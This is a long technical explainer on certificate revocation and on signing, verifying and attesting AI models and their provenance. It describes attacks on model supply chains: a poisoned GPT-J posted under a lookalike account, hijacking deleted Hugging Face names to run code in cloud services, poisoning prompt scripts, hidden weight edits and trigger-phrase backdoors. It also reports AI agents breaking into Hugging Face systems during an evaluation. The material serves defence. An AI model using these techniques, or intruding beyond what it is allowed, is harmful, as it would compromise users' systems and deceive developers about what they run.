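Sharing can therefore improve availability, provided that signing requires fewer shares than exist. The figures are too optimistic if the directors all depend on one building or one piece of equipment. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony by four days because a safe would not open. If two of three directors permanently lose their shares, the key cannot be recovered.

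### How verifiers learn that a key is bad

A certificate authority that learns of a stolen key revokes the certificate. Verifiers can find out by downloading the authority's signed list of revoked certificates, by asking the authority about a particular certificate when they need to check it, or by receiving a list from the maker of their software. Mozilla used the last method with the eMudhra keys. Jackson reports that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, without users having to update or restart. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple's devices on the 19th and Microsoft's platforms on the 20th.

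A verifier that can't reach the authority must either reject the certificate or accept it without checking for revocation. Rejecting is safer, but it would stop a hospital from opening its software whenever the authority's server failed, so most programs accept. This makes the check much less useful, because an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the check too. Adam Langley, then an engineer at Google, compared such checks in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Jackson therefore told software makers that they could rely on the normal process for the eMudhra revocation only if their programs checked reliably and rejected certificates when they got no answer.

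Many programs never check whether a certificate has been revoked. Linux has no uniform built-in mechanism for this, so the Go team put the block into Go's own certificate-checking code and released it about seven and a half hours after learning of the problem. Node.js, several Python tools and the main Linux distributions needed their own updates. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of the products that contain lists of trusted certificates. Old software that ignores revocation could trust the weak certificates until their expiry date in April 2040.

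Revocation can also hurt people whose keys are safe. When Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the list it supplies to other software, Jackson warned that users of that software would be unable to reach some honest servers until those servers changed certificates. Certificate authorities may also revoke for reasons unrelated to security. Cimpanu (2026), in *Sanctions force CAs to revoke TLS certs in Iran, Russia*, reports that government networks and banks were disrupted after authorities revoked certificates because of US sanctions. A government that depends on a foreign certificate authority should have a second way to prove who owns its keys.

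### Choosing the date of a revocation

A timestamp can keep a software signature valid after the signing certificate is revoked, as well as after it expires. Windows accepts a signature if it was timestamped before the revocation takes effect, so the date the certificate authority chooses determines which files stop working.

Suppose Heron, the invented software company from the previous section, received its certificate in January and released a program in February. A thief copied the key in March, signed one piece of malware in April and another in mid-May. In June, Heron discovers the May malware but not the April one. The authority could choose any of three dates:

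| Revocation takes effect from | Heron's February program | April malware | May malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, when the certificate began | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 1 May, before the known malware | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| June, when Heron found out | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The January date is safest, but customers can't install the February program until Heron signs it again and sends out new copies. The June date doesn't disrupt Heron's customers, but it leaves all the existing malware trusted. Choosing the middle date requires knowing when the misuse began. Adobe chose a date like this in 2012, when its October revocation applied to files signed after 10 July.

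### Four failures with different causes

Stuxnet, a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, was discovered in June 2010. Its makers had signed its drivers (the programs that let Windows control hardware) with private keys belonging to Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies. Nobody has publicly established how they got the keys. The companies had offices in the same science park, which led to speculation about a burglary. The certificate authority VeriSign revoked both certificates in July 2010. Realtek's had already expired in June, but the signature made with it had stayed valid because it was timestamped before the certificate expired.

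In July 2024, the security company Binarly described a failure it named PKfail. Most PCs have a feature called Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the first programs that run when the machine starts. The manufacturer's Platform Key controls changes to the other keys Secure Boot uses. American Megatrends, a supplier of start-up software, had given manufacturers sample Platform Keys with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", but some manufacturers shipped computers with them. One of the private keys had leaked onto GitHub in a file with a four-character password, and more than 200 models from companies including Dell, Acer and Intel relied on it. An attacker with administrator access to one of these computers could approve malware that runs before Windows does. There is no higher key that can revoke the Platform Key, so each manufacturer had to issue new firmware.

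In April 2026, attackers contacted the support team of the certificate authority DigiCert by chat and sent a malicious program disguised as a screenshot. SecurityWeek reports that the program infected two computers, one of which DigiCert overlooked until 14 April. Support staff could see the initialization codes for customers' pending orders, and a code plus an approved order was enough to obtain the certificate. The attackers didn't steal any customer's existing key. They could get certificates for keys of their own, so the rule that keys must be in hardware gave no protection.

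DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that attackers had obtained 27 of them, that DigiCert revoked the other 33 as a precaution, and that an outside researcher discovered the misuse. NewMaxx writes that the attackers signed malware with the 27, but DigiCert's statement, as quoted by SANS, mentions only a "few". SANS also reports that DigiCert backdated the revocations to the day of issue. Backdating was an easy choice for the 27, since no honest company had signed anything with them, but any customer among the other 33 who had already released software would have had to sign it again.

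| Case | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Someone obtained two companies' private keys | Revoke the certificates and keep new keys in hardware |
| PKfail, 2024 | Manufacturers shipped test keys, and one leaked | Install new firmware on every affected model |
| DigiCert, 2026 | Intruders collected certificates meant for customers | Revoke from the day of issue and hide the codes from support staff |
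| eMudhra, 2026 | A faulty ceremony produced guessable keys | Block the certificates in every product and check new public keys before use |

Of the four causes, an HSM would have helped against only the first, and only if the thieves copied the keys from ordinary computers.

### Replacing the Secure Boot certificates

Replacing signing keys can be slow even when it is planned. Nearly every Windows PC sold since 2012 contains the same Secure Boot certificates, which Microsoft created in 2011. Two of them expired in June 2026 and a third in October.

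The computers kept working because start-up firmware generally ignores expiry dates. The firmware can't rely on the computer's clock, which may be wrong or reset. But a PC without the 2023 replacements can no longer receive some security fixes for the start-up process, including new entries for its list of forbidden programs, so it becomes easier to attack over time. It may also fail to start newer versions of Linux, whose first start-up program carries a Microsoft signature.

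Microsoft distributes the replacement certificates through Windows Update, but it needs manufacturers' help with one of them. The certificate that authorises changes to the lists of permitted and forbidden programs must be signed with the manufacturer's Platform Key, so each manufacturer had to sign Microsoft's new one. A manufacturer that has closed down or lost its private key can't do this. Administrators also have to manually update machines that have no internet connection.

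### How long a certificate should last

Under a CA/Browser Forum rule, code-signing certificates issued since 1 March 2026 may last at most 460 days, down from 39 months. The limit for website certificates is falling much faster and is scheduled by the Forum to reach 47 days by March 2029.

Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails. If eMudhra's intermediate certificates had lasted one year, they would have expired in April 2026, six months before anyone reported the weak keys. Short lifetimes also make it easier to choose a revocation date. Microsoft's cloud signing service issues certificates that last three days, so revoking one from its first day disables only the software signed in those three days. An organisation that replaces its certificates every few weeks is also less likely to discover only after 15 years that some of its equipment can't accept new ones.

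The objection is that each renewal takes work and can go wrong. A company that forgets to renew can't release an urgent fix until it has a new certificate. If the key is in a physical token, renewal may involve a courier. The change from 39 months to 460 days means about two and a half times as many renewals. Renewals can also attract thieves. Antipov (2026), in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, reports that the codes stolen from DigiCert were meant for customers who were renewing. He attributes the theft to GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese group that has used at least 75 certificates from DigiCert and elsewhere since 2024.

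A 460-day limit also does little against thieves who work quickly. They can sign and timestamp malware on the first day, and it will pass signature checks until someone revokes the certificate, even after the certificate expires. The DigiCert attackers had only weeks before the revocations began.

Short lifetimes make most sense where software can handle the renewals, as it does for most websites. Each replacement of a root key kept in a safe requires another key ceremony, which can go wrong, as it did when one produced eMudhra's weak keys.

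## How an AI model is signed and checked

A publisher with a well-guarded key still has to decide what to sign. A released AI model is a folder of files, and most of them affect how it behaves:

| Files | What they do | What an attacker could achieve by changing them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, often split into dozens of files | Hold the numbers that training produced | Different answers, perhaps only on certain topics |
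| Configuration | Gives the size and number of layers and the default settings | A model that fails, or that loads somebody else's code |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered pieces for the model, and back again | Swapped words in questions or answers |
| Prompt template | Combines instructions, the user's question and earlier replies into one text | A hidden instruction in every conversation |
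| Code (some models only) | Defines an unusual design or prepares the input | Any program the attacker likes, running on the user's computer |

The weights make up nearly all of the download, but an attacker can change many of the other files with a text editor.

### Why a repository name is weak evidence

Most programs fetch a model by a name such as AIOrg/Translator_v1, which combines an account name and a model name. Two accounts on Hugging Face can't have the same name at the same time, but they can have very similar ones. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then published the edited model as a demonstration under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

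An attacker can also take over a genuine name that its owner has given up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Programs that request one of the deleted account's models normally get an error, so somebody may notice. The danger is greater if the owner first moved the models to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same request fetches the attacker's model.

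Unit 42 got its own code to run on two cloud services by registering the names of Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. Google's Vertex AI offers models from Hugging Face and puts a green tick beside those it has verified as deployable. Some of the ticked models came from such accounts. The researchers registered one of these account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server, and gained access to the container where Vertex AI ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that fetch models under names a stranger could claim. It reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment.

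Unit 42 advises developers to request an exact version of a model by its commit ID, a hash that identifies one state of the repository. A stranger's replacement would have a different ID, so the download would fail. But the developer needs a new ID for every version, and the ID doesn't show who wrote that version. If the developer knows which signer to expect, a signature lets them check who signed each version without a new ID.

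### What the July 2026 break-in showed

An intruder who breaks into the website itself doesn't need to claim a name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how autonomous AI agents broke into part of the company's production systems. The agents were OpenAI's and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models.

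The company made this statement early, while it was still assessing what the agents had accessed. The lack of evidence of tampering was reassuring, but it is weaker than a check of every model. Outsiders could not easily do that check, since they would have needed an older copy of each model or a hash they had recorded before the break-in. If a developer had signed a model before uploading it, anyone with the developer's public key could have checked the stored files without relying on Hugging Face's records.

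### From a folder to one signature

A developer could sign each file separately, but an attacker could then combine this year's weights with last year's template, and every signature would be valid. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends one signature over the whole collection. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) works this way. The signing program does the following:

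1. It hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes the names and hashes into a manifest with a fixed order and layout, because even an extra space would change the manifest's own hash. It can also hash all the hashes together to get a single fingerprint for the model, which other documents can cite.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for making claims about software.
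4. It signs the statement and places both in an "envelope". The envelope has a label for the type of content, and the signature covers the label too, so nobody can pass the statement off as another kind of document.
5. It adds the certificate or other information about the key, along with any log records and timestamps, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle. OMS uses this file format even if the signer doesn't use Sigstore's services.

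Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the envelope keeps the manifest and the signature together, so the publisher has only one extra file to distribute. The signature is "detached", meaning it is stored alongside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged, so older programs that don't support signatures can still load the model.

To check a model, the verifier goes through these steps:

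1. Check the signature on the statement, and check that the signer is the expected one.
2. Read the expected hashes from the manifest.
3. Hash the files that are actually on the disk.
4. Compare the two sets, and reject the model if any hash differs or any file is missing.

The verifier should also check for files that aren't in the manifest. If somebody adds one, every listed hash still matches, but the program that loads the model may use the added file. CoSAI suggests that model-sharing sites reject uploads that contain unlisted files.

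Because the manifest lists each file separately, a user can also check only part of a model. This is convenient when a site offers the same weights in two formats and the user needs just one. Checking only part is safe only if the program never loads the unchecked files.

### Keys, certificates or Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose how a verifier learns whose signature it is. Maruseac and colleagues explain that the publisher can use a bare key, a certificate or Sigstore without changing the rest of the format.

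A bare key is the simplest choice. It works well inside a company that can install the public key on all its servers. It is less convenient for a public release because the key comes with no name or expiry date.

A certificate adds both, but the user still needs a trustworthy copy of it or its root certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells the user to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. The user gets better protection by saving the certificate once, comparing it with a copy from another source, and reusing it for later models. The signature is also useful when a model arrives by another route, such as a colleague's disk.

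With Sigstore, the developer has no long-lived key to protect, but the public log of signatures could reveal a model before the developer announces it. To avoid this, the developer can run a private copy of Sigstore.

This flexibility is useful now that the security of P-256 keys is in doubt. A publisher can re-sign an existing manifest with a different type of key, and the hashes in it remain reliable as long as SHA-256 is secure.

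### Seventy seconds of hashing

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. The weights take up 140 GB. (NVIDIA's catalogue lists a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131.43 GB, so this is a realistic size.) If a processor core hashes 2 GB per second, it needs

140 / 2 = 70 seconds.

The manifest for a few dozen files is a few kilobytes, and signing it takes a fraction of a second. Nearly all the computation goes into hashing the files, which each verifier has to repeat.

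A 70-second check adds little to a 20-minute download of the model on a fast connection. For a cloud service that starts the model 100 times a day, the checks add up to almost two hours, and operators under pressure may be tempted to skip them.

Hashing several files at once can save time. SHA-256 has to work through a single file in order, since the result for each block feeds into the next, but separate files don't depend on each other. If the weights are in 32 equal files, eight cores can hash four each and finish in about 9 seconds, provided the disk can deliver 16 GB per second. At 7 GB per second, the check takes 20 seconds however many cores are available.

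A model stored in one huge file doesn't benefit from this, so CoSAI suggests hashing portions of the file separately. The signer and the verifier then have to divide the file at the same points.

### Hashing on graphics processors

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain thousands of small computing units. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the GPU as well. Its software divides a model in GPU memory into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

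They tested it on models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The main comparison was between an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and Sigstore's ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD processor:

| Hash function and GPU | How many times faster than the processor |
|---|---:|
| SHA-3 on the RTX A6000, best case | 269 |
| SHA-256 on the RTX A6000, range across models and methods | 1.1 to 30 |
| SHA-256 on an A100, best case | 52 |

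The SHA-3 figure is much less relevant to most signed models than the SHA-256 figures. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, so the GPU has less of an advantage with that algorithm. The comparison also favours the GPU because Sigstore's method hashes the model as one long stream, which leaves most of the processor's 64 cores idle. Hashing separate files in parallel would narrow the gap without a GPU.

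The largest test model took up 8.6 GB, about a sixteenth of the 140 GB example. The RTX A6000 has 48 GB of memory, so a 140 GB model would have to be spread over several cards or pass through one card in pieces. Gan and Ghodsi's best method needs only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model, while the simplest one makes a second copy of all the weights.

Sentry took 8.94 milliseconds to sign on the GPU, but it does this by copying the private key into GPU memory, where a hardware security module can't protect it. A publisher can keep the key in the module by hashing on the GPU and sending the module only the final hash. The root of a Merkle tree differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the signer and verifier must agree on the hashing method.

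Sentry checks training data too. Training programs usually shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary hash, so Sentry hashes each item separately and adds up the results, giving the same sum in any order. On a set of small images, the check took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing data, compared with 41% when it ran on the processor. But the sum is complete only after the program has been through the whole dataset, so by the time Sentry detects a bad item, the model has already trained on it once.

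Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar system for Intel's GPUs. They write that it cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they don't give timings for particular models, so Sentry's measurements are a better guide. Their claim is plausible, since by their figures the link from main memory to the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so 100 GB takes at least three seconds to arrive. They also give a checking time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which could be true only of data already in GPU memory.

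### Who signs, and when

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed each model just before publishing it in its NGC catalogue, which marks signed models with a "Signed" badge. The signature on its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA released those files, but not that they match what Meta released. To check that, a user would need a hash or signature from Meta.

Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models, has prototyped a more automatic approach, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). A developer uploads a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it in the background. To do this, Kaggle vouches for the developer's account, gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore and stores the signature with the model. Developers don't have to learn new tools, which removes a common reason for not signing.

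The disadvantage is that the site, or an intruder who controls its login system, can sign as any of its users. Also, if the certificate identifies the developer only by account name, a stranger who re-registers an abandoned name can get a valid certificate for it. Adding an account number that the site never reuses would prevent this.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is true only if the developer signs with a key or login that the distributor doesn't control, and users check the signature.

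A signature added at upload also can't reveal changes made between training and publication. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that model-sharing sites don't show whether an upload matches what the developer trained. They want developers to sign models during training. CoSAI agrees, because an insider could alter the model before publication, and also sees value in signing the model again at publication.

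Unit 42 found a flaw in Google's Vertex AI toolkit that could have let an outsider hijack a customer's upload and substitute a poisoned model. The toolkit placed uploads in an online storage folder with a predictable name and didn't check who owned the folder. Google has fixed the flaw. A signature made before the upload would have exposed the substitution, as long as somebody checked it before running the model.

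On Hugging Face, developers can sign changes to a repository with a PGP key, and the site marks those changes as verified. They can also upload an OMS signature like any other file. IBM has done this since October 2025 for Granite 4.0, a family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Nobody appears to keep a public list of which other leading developers sign. Someone who wants to use a model from DeepSeek, Qwen or Mistral has to look for a signature in the repository and find out from the developer which signer to expect.

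### Signed weights with an unsigned template

A publisher may sign a model's weights, since they are the valuable part, but not the small text files that accompany them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers altered the script that passes text to and from the model, along with a settings file that the script reads. Together, these changes made the script add text to the model's answers. For safety, the researchers used a harmless banner as the added text. Each file looked harmless enough on its own that a scanner examining one file at a time could miss the connection.

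The researchers tried this with 15 models. In the main test, on five recent ones, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. When they simulated signing that covered the weights but not the script and the settings file, the rate was still 75% to 82%. This drop probably overstates the benefit, because signing the weights cannot affect what the script does. The researchers attribute rates below 100% to how the tests displayed, read and filtered the answers.

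Arif and colleagues argue that signing the entire bundle, and checking it when the model runs, would block the attack. They didn't measure this, but it follows from how a manifest works, since a changed script would no longer match its hash. The defense works only if the files were clean when the publisher signed them and the user insists on that publisher's signature.

The script often comes from a different source than the model. A developer may take the weights from a well-known company and copy the surrounding code from a demonstration on GitHub. The company can't sign code it has never seen, so the developer has to check the model's signature, review the rest and then sign the combination. Arif and colleagues also propose a small program that compares the script with an approved hash each time the model answers, which would catch changes made after the application was installed.

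### Checking again at loading

A signature check applies only to the files as they were when checked. If a company checks a model when it arrives in January and loads it from a shared disk in June, anyone with write access to the disk could have changed it in between. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking a model whenever somebody uploads it, deploys it or uses it as the starting point for another model. CoSAI advises checking right after the download and, ideally, again just before the model is loaded into memory.

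Checking a model file immediately before loading it can still leave time for tampering. Spoczynski and Melara's sample code, for example, reads the file once to hash it and again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. It is safer to read the file into protected memory once, check that copy, and load the model from it. The sample code also marks the model as verified as soon as it has computed a hash, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. The code is only an illustration, but real programs can easily contain the same mistakes.

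An attacker with deep access to the machine might still alter the data as it travels from main memory to the GPU. Sentry therefore hashes the weights on the GPU for security as well as speed. It checks them after they reach GPU memory, so it would detect changes made on the disk or along the way.

Anyone who fully controls the machine can disable the check. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's system is secure. Spoczynski and Melara want the hardware to prove that the check took place, but this depends on Intel security features that they describe as still to come.

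### When a correctly signed model is harmful

Weight files saved in Python's "pickle" format, which developers have long used for models, can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. If a developer's computer is infected, malicious instructions may end up in the file before the developer signs it. Every hash will match and the signature will be valid, but the malicious code will still run as soon as a user loads the model. Automatic signing at upload has the same limitation, because the site signs whatever the account holder sends.

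The safetensors format avoids this danger by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule a company can apply in addition to checking signatures. Such a ban doesn't cover separate code files in the repository. Loading programs often require the user's permission before running these files, and a user who sees a valid signature may agree too quickly. It is better to read the code first, or run the model in an isolated environment without passwords or internet access.

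Weights that contain no code can still cause harm. An attacker who influences training can give a model a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in the input. The backdoor is spread across millions of weights that look like any others, and neither a file scanner nor a signature check will find it.

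## Signed statements about how a model was made

A backdoor gets into a model's weights during training, so a user who worries about one needs to know how the developer trained the model. The signature on a release supports the claim that Heron, the invented software company from earlier sections, released the files, but not that they came from a particular set of data, code and training run. Publishers usually describe the training in a model card, a short document that accompanies the model, but Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that users have to take the card at face value.

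### One attestation, field by field

An attestation is a signed statement about an object. Suppose Heron trains a translation model, and its training system issues this one at the end of the run:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | heron-translate-1, whose manifest has the hash 7c1e… |
| Type of claim | Training record |
| Claim | Training ran from 3 to 9 March 2026 on dataset 52ab…, with code version e90f… |
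| Signer | Heron's training platform |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 18:02, according to a timestamp authority |

The first three rows follow in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the format that the OpenSSF tools also use for a model's manifest. The subject's hash ties the claim to particular files, so nobody can attach the record to a different model. Anyone who later obtains a copy of the dataset can use the dataset's hash to check that it is the same one, but the hash reveals nothing about the data.

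CoSAI lists other claims that developers can sign in this way, such as a model's score on a benchmark. Every claim ends with "as attested by identity A", and the user has to decide whether to trust A before checking the signature.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) suggest adding much more to a training record, including library versions, learning rate, random seeds, chip type and a hash of the training log. They propose that companies check these records automatically, then admit, quarantine or block each model. They have not yet tested the idea.

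### in-toto, SLSA and bills of materials

Software often goes through several parties, such as a builder and a tester, before release. With in-toto, each party signs a record of its step that includes hashes of the files it received and produced. If the tester's input doesn't match the builder's output, somebody changed the software in between.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets standards for the systems that produce such records. SignPath, a code-signing company, summarises SLSA's three build levels. At level 1, a record exists, but users can't fully trust it. At level 2, a hosted service creates and signs the record, so it no longer comes from a developer's laptop. At level 3, each build also runs in an isolated environment that the service discards afterwards. SLSA offers little protection against a malicious producer.

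A bill of materials lists what a product contains. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets. SLSA's introduction compares the bill to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA to the hygiene rules that make the label credible. If a dataset turns out to be contaminated, a company can search its bills for models that used it. But as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes, a bill doesn't record how a change came about or whether a person reviewed it. Some entries may also be guesses. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved.

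CoSAI arranges these practices in three levels of maturity:

1. The developer signs the model's files.
2. Each model's record also points to the signed records of the models and datasets it came from.
3. Detailed attestations describe how the developer made the model, and software checks them against a policy, such as a ban on unapproved training data.

### A training run that nobody can repeat

Users of ordinary software can sometimes check the build record instead of trusting it, by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite tests in which over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, came out identical when rebuilt.

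Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training a model to building software, with the training code as the source code and the data as one of the inputs. The comparison fails when someone tries to repeat the build. Cesarano and Monperrus explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and that the order affects rounding. If a chip keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Such differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs with the same code and data can produce different weights, and a hash mismatch doesn't prove that a developer lied about how a model was trained.

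Developers can make a training run exactly repeatable by forcing a fixed order of operations on identical hardware, though this usually slows training. To repeat the run, a verifier would also need the developer's private data and, for the largest models, many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

The verifier has to trust whoever signed the record. In the words of an early version of SLSA, "there is no option but to trust the builder." An attacker who controls the training cluster can obtain a valid record for a backdoored model. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that in-toto and SLSA only move the problem from the model to the signer.

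Researchers have tried to replace this trust with proofs. In one method that Meiklejohn and colleagues review, the developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, but must also hand over the entire dataset. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the dataset private, because they show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but as of May 2025 none had worked at the scale of large models. Even a perfect proof would show only that Heron trained on dataset 52ab…, which might be poisoned. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

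Meiklejohn and colleagues recommend a less demanding step, in which developers commit to their data. Heron signs the root of a Merkle tree of its documents' hashes, and can later prove that one document is included without revealing the others. If it sorts the hashes, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing the two neighbouring entries that the missing hash would fall between. But Heron may have trained on documents it left out of the tree. And changing a single comma gives a document a new hash, so a proof of absence doesn't rule out a near copy.

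Cesarano and Monperrus suggest relying on trust only for the training itself. Outsiders could repeat the more predictable steps before and after it, such as cleaning the data or converting the files, and compare hashes as they would for ordinary software.

### From the base model to a file on a laptop

Suppose Lark, another invented company, fine-tunes Heron's model by training it further on a small set of medical letters. A hobbyist then merges Lark's version with a third company's model by averaging their weights. A volunteer then quantises the merged model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a laptop.

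Each step changes the weights, so the files no longer match the manifest that Heron signed. The signature is right to fail, because Heron never approved the new files. To restore a link, each person can sign an attestation that identifies the previous model by its hash:

| Step | What the new record has to identify | Can an outsider repeat the step exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Heron's model, the letters, the code and the settings | Rarely |
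| Merging | Both parent models and the share of each | Usually |
| Quantisation | The merged model, the rounding recipe, any calibration file and the software build | Yes, if the record is complete |

The laptop's owner can trace the records from the newest back to Heron's. The records show who is responsible for each change, but Heron's approval doesn't cover the final file.

Signed statements about training data can also help trace a dataset to the models trained on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could do this automatically, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

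C2PA is the group behind a standard for labelling the origin of images and video. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the base model and the new data as signed "ingredients" of a fine-tuned model. It also covers adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model without changing the original weights. Heron's signature stays valid when a user loads an adapter, even though the model may then behave quite differently. The adapter therefore needs its own signature and a record of the exact base model it belongs to.

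SLSA's format has a list of dependencies with a hash for each, and a merged model's record could list both parents there. Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent a model with several parents therefore seems too strong. However, there is no agreed way to describe how the parents were combined.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete chain of records from the training data to each answer a model gives, with each record containing the hash of the one before it. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It isn't an IETF standard, and it expired in October 2026. The proposal would also need a new signature algorithm, because it uses P-256 throughout. One of its sample records states that all 15 million training documents are licensed and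 that screening for poisoned documents flagged none, but the hashes can't confirm either claim.

### Rebuilding popular quantised models

Even quantisation, which ought to be the easiest of these steps to check, can produce different weights on two computers. In a typical 4-bit file, each small block of weights shares a scale, and the program stores each weight as a whole number of steps on that scale. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.35 is 3.5 steps, which rounds to 4. If the scale is 0.1001, the same weight is 3.4965 steps, which rounds to 3. The program searches for the best scale for each block, so a tiny rounding difference during the search can change the scale and therefore the stored weights.

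Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Two contained no weights. For each of the other 198, they read the header of one file, along with the model card, to find out whether an outsider could obtain everything needed to rebuild it:

- The full-precision weights were available, together with any calibration file, for 148 of the 198. (A calibration file contains statistics on which weights matter most.) This count is generous, because for a fine-tuned model it accepts the weights of the parent.
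- The version of llama.cpp, the usual quantising program, appeared on 19 model cards.
- A full record of how the publisher had compiled that program appeared nowhere. One card gave some of the settings.

None of the 198 repositories disclosed enough for a rebuild, partly because the GGUF format has no field for compiler settings. This result measures what publishers disclose, so the files may still be reproducible.

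Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher had shared the weights and calibration files. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one. They then added two missing facts: the precision of each part of the model, which they could read from the published file, and whether the compiler had fused multiplications and additions into single operations, which round once instead of twice. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight on an x86 computer (the type in most PCs) and five on an ARM one. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor of the machine compiling it.

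They could not recreate the calibration file for one of the models. Starting from the same text, they got slightly different values in all 186 entries, and 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data changed as a result. A publisher therefore has to release the exact file and sign its hash.

Turning off the fused operations solves the compiler problem. It gave identical files on both types of computer for all four quantisation formats in the main test, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model checked. As of September 2026, llama.cpp didn't turn them off by default.

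The volunteer could sign the quantised file, but a dishonest volunteer could sign a backdoored one just as easily. Sharif's draft would have the record list the rounding error in each layer, so verifiers could reject a file with unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai's experiments suggest this isn't enough. They made small edits to the stored numbers for a single word, each too small for their own statistical tests to detect. In two of three trials, this changed the model's answer, and one model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

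An exact rebuild would expose any such edit. Liu and Tsai therefore want whoever quantises a model to sign a list of all the inputs. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantisation and publish the results in a transparency log, so the laptop's owner wouldn't have to do the rebuild. These checks would not catch a publisher who designs the original weights to produce harmful behaviour only after honest quantisation.

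### Which model is the server running?

Many leading models run only on a company's servers, so users have no files to hash. A provider could save money by serving a smaller or more heavily quantised model under the same name. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion parameters can't tell it from one with 7 billion that answers their questions well. Providers also update models without announcing it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog.

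*From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical test that customers can run to compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, its median detection rate across various alterations was 77.4%. If the weights aren't public, a customer can use the developer's own service as the reference, as in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), but this can't reveal whether the developer is honest. A provider might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

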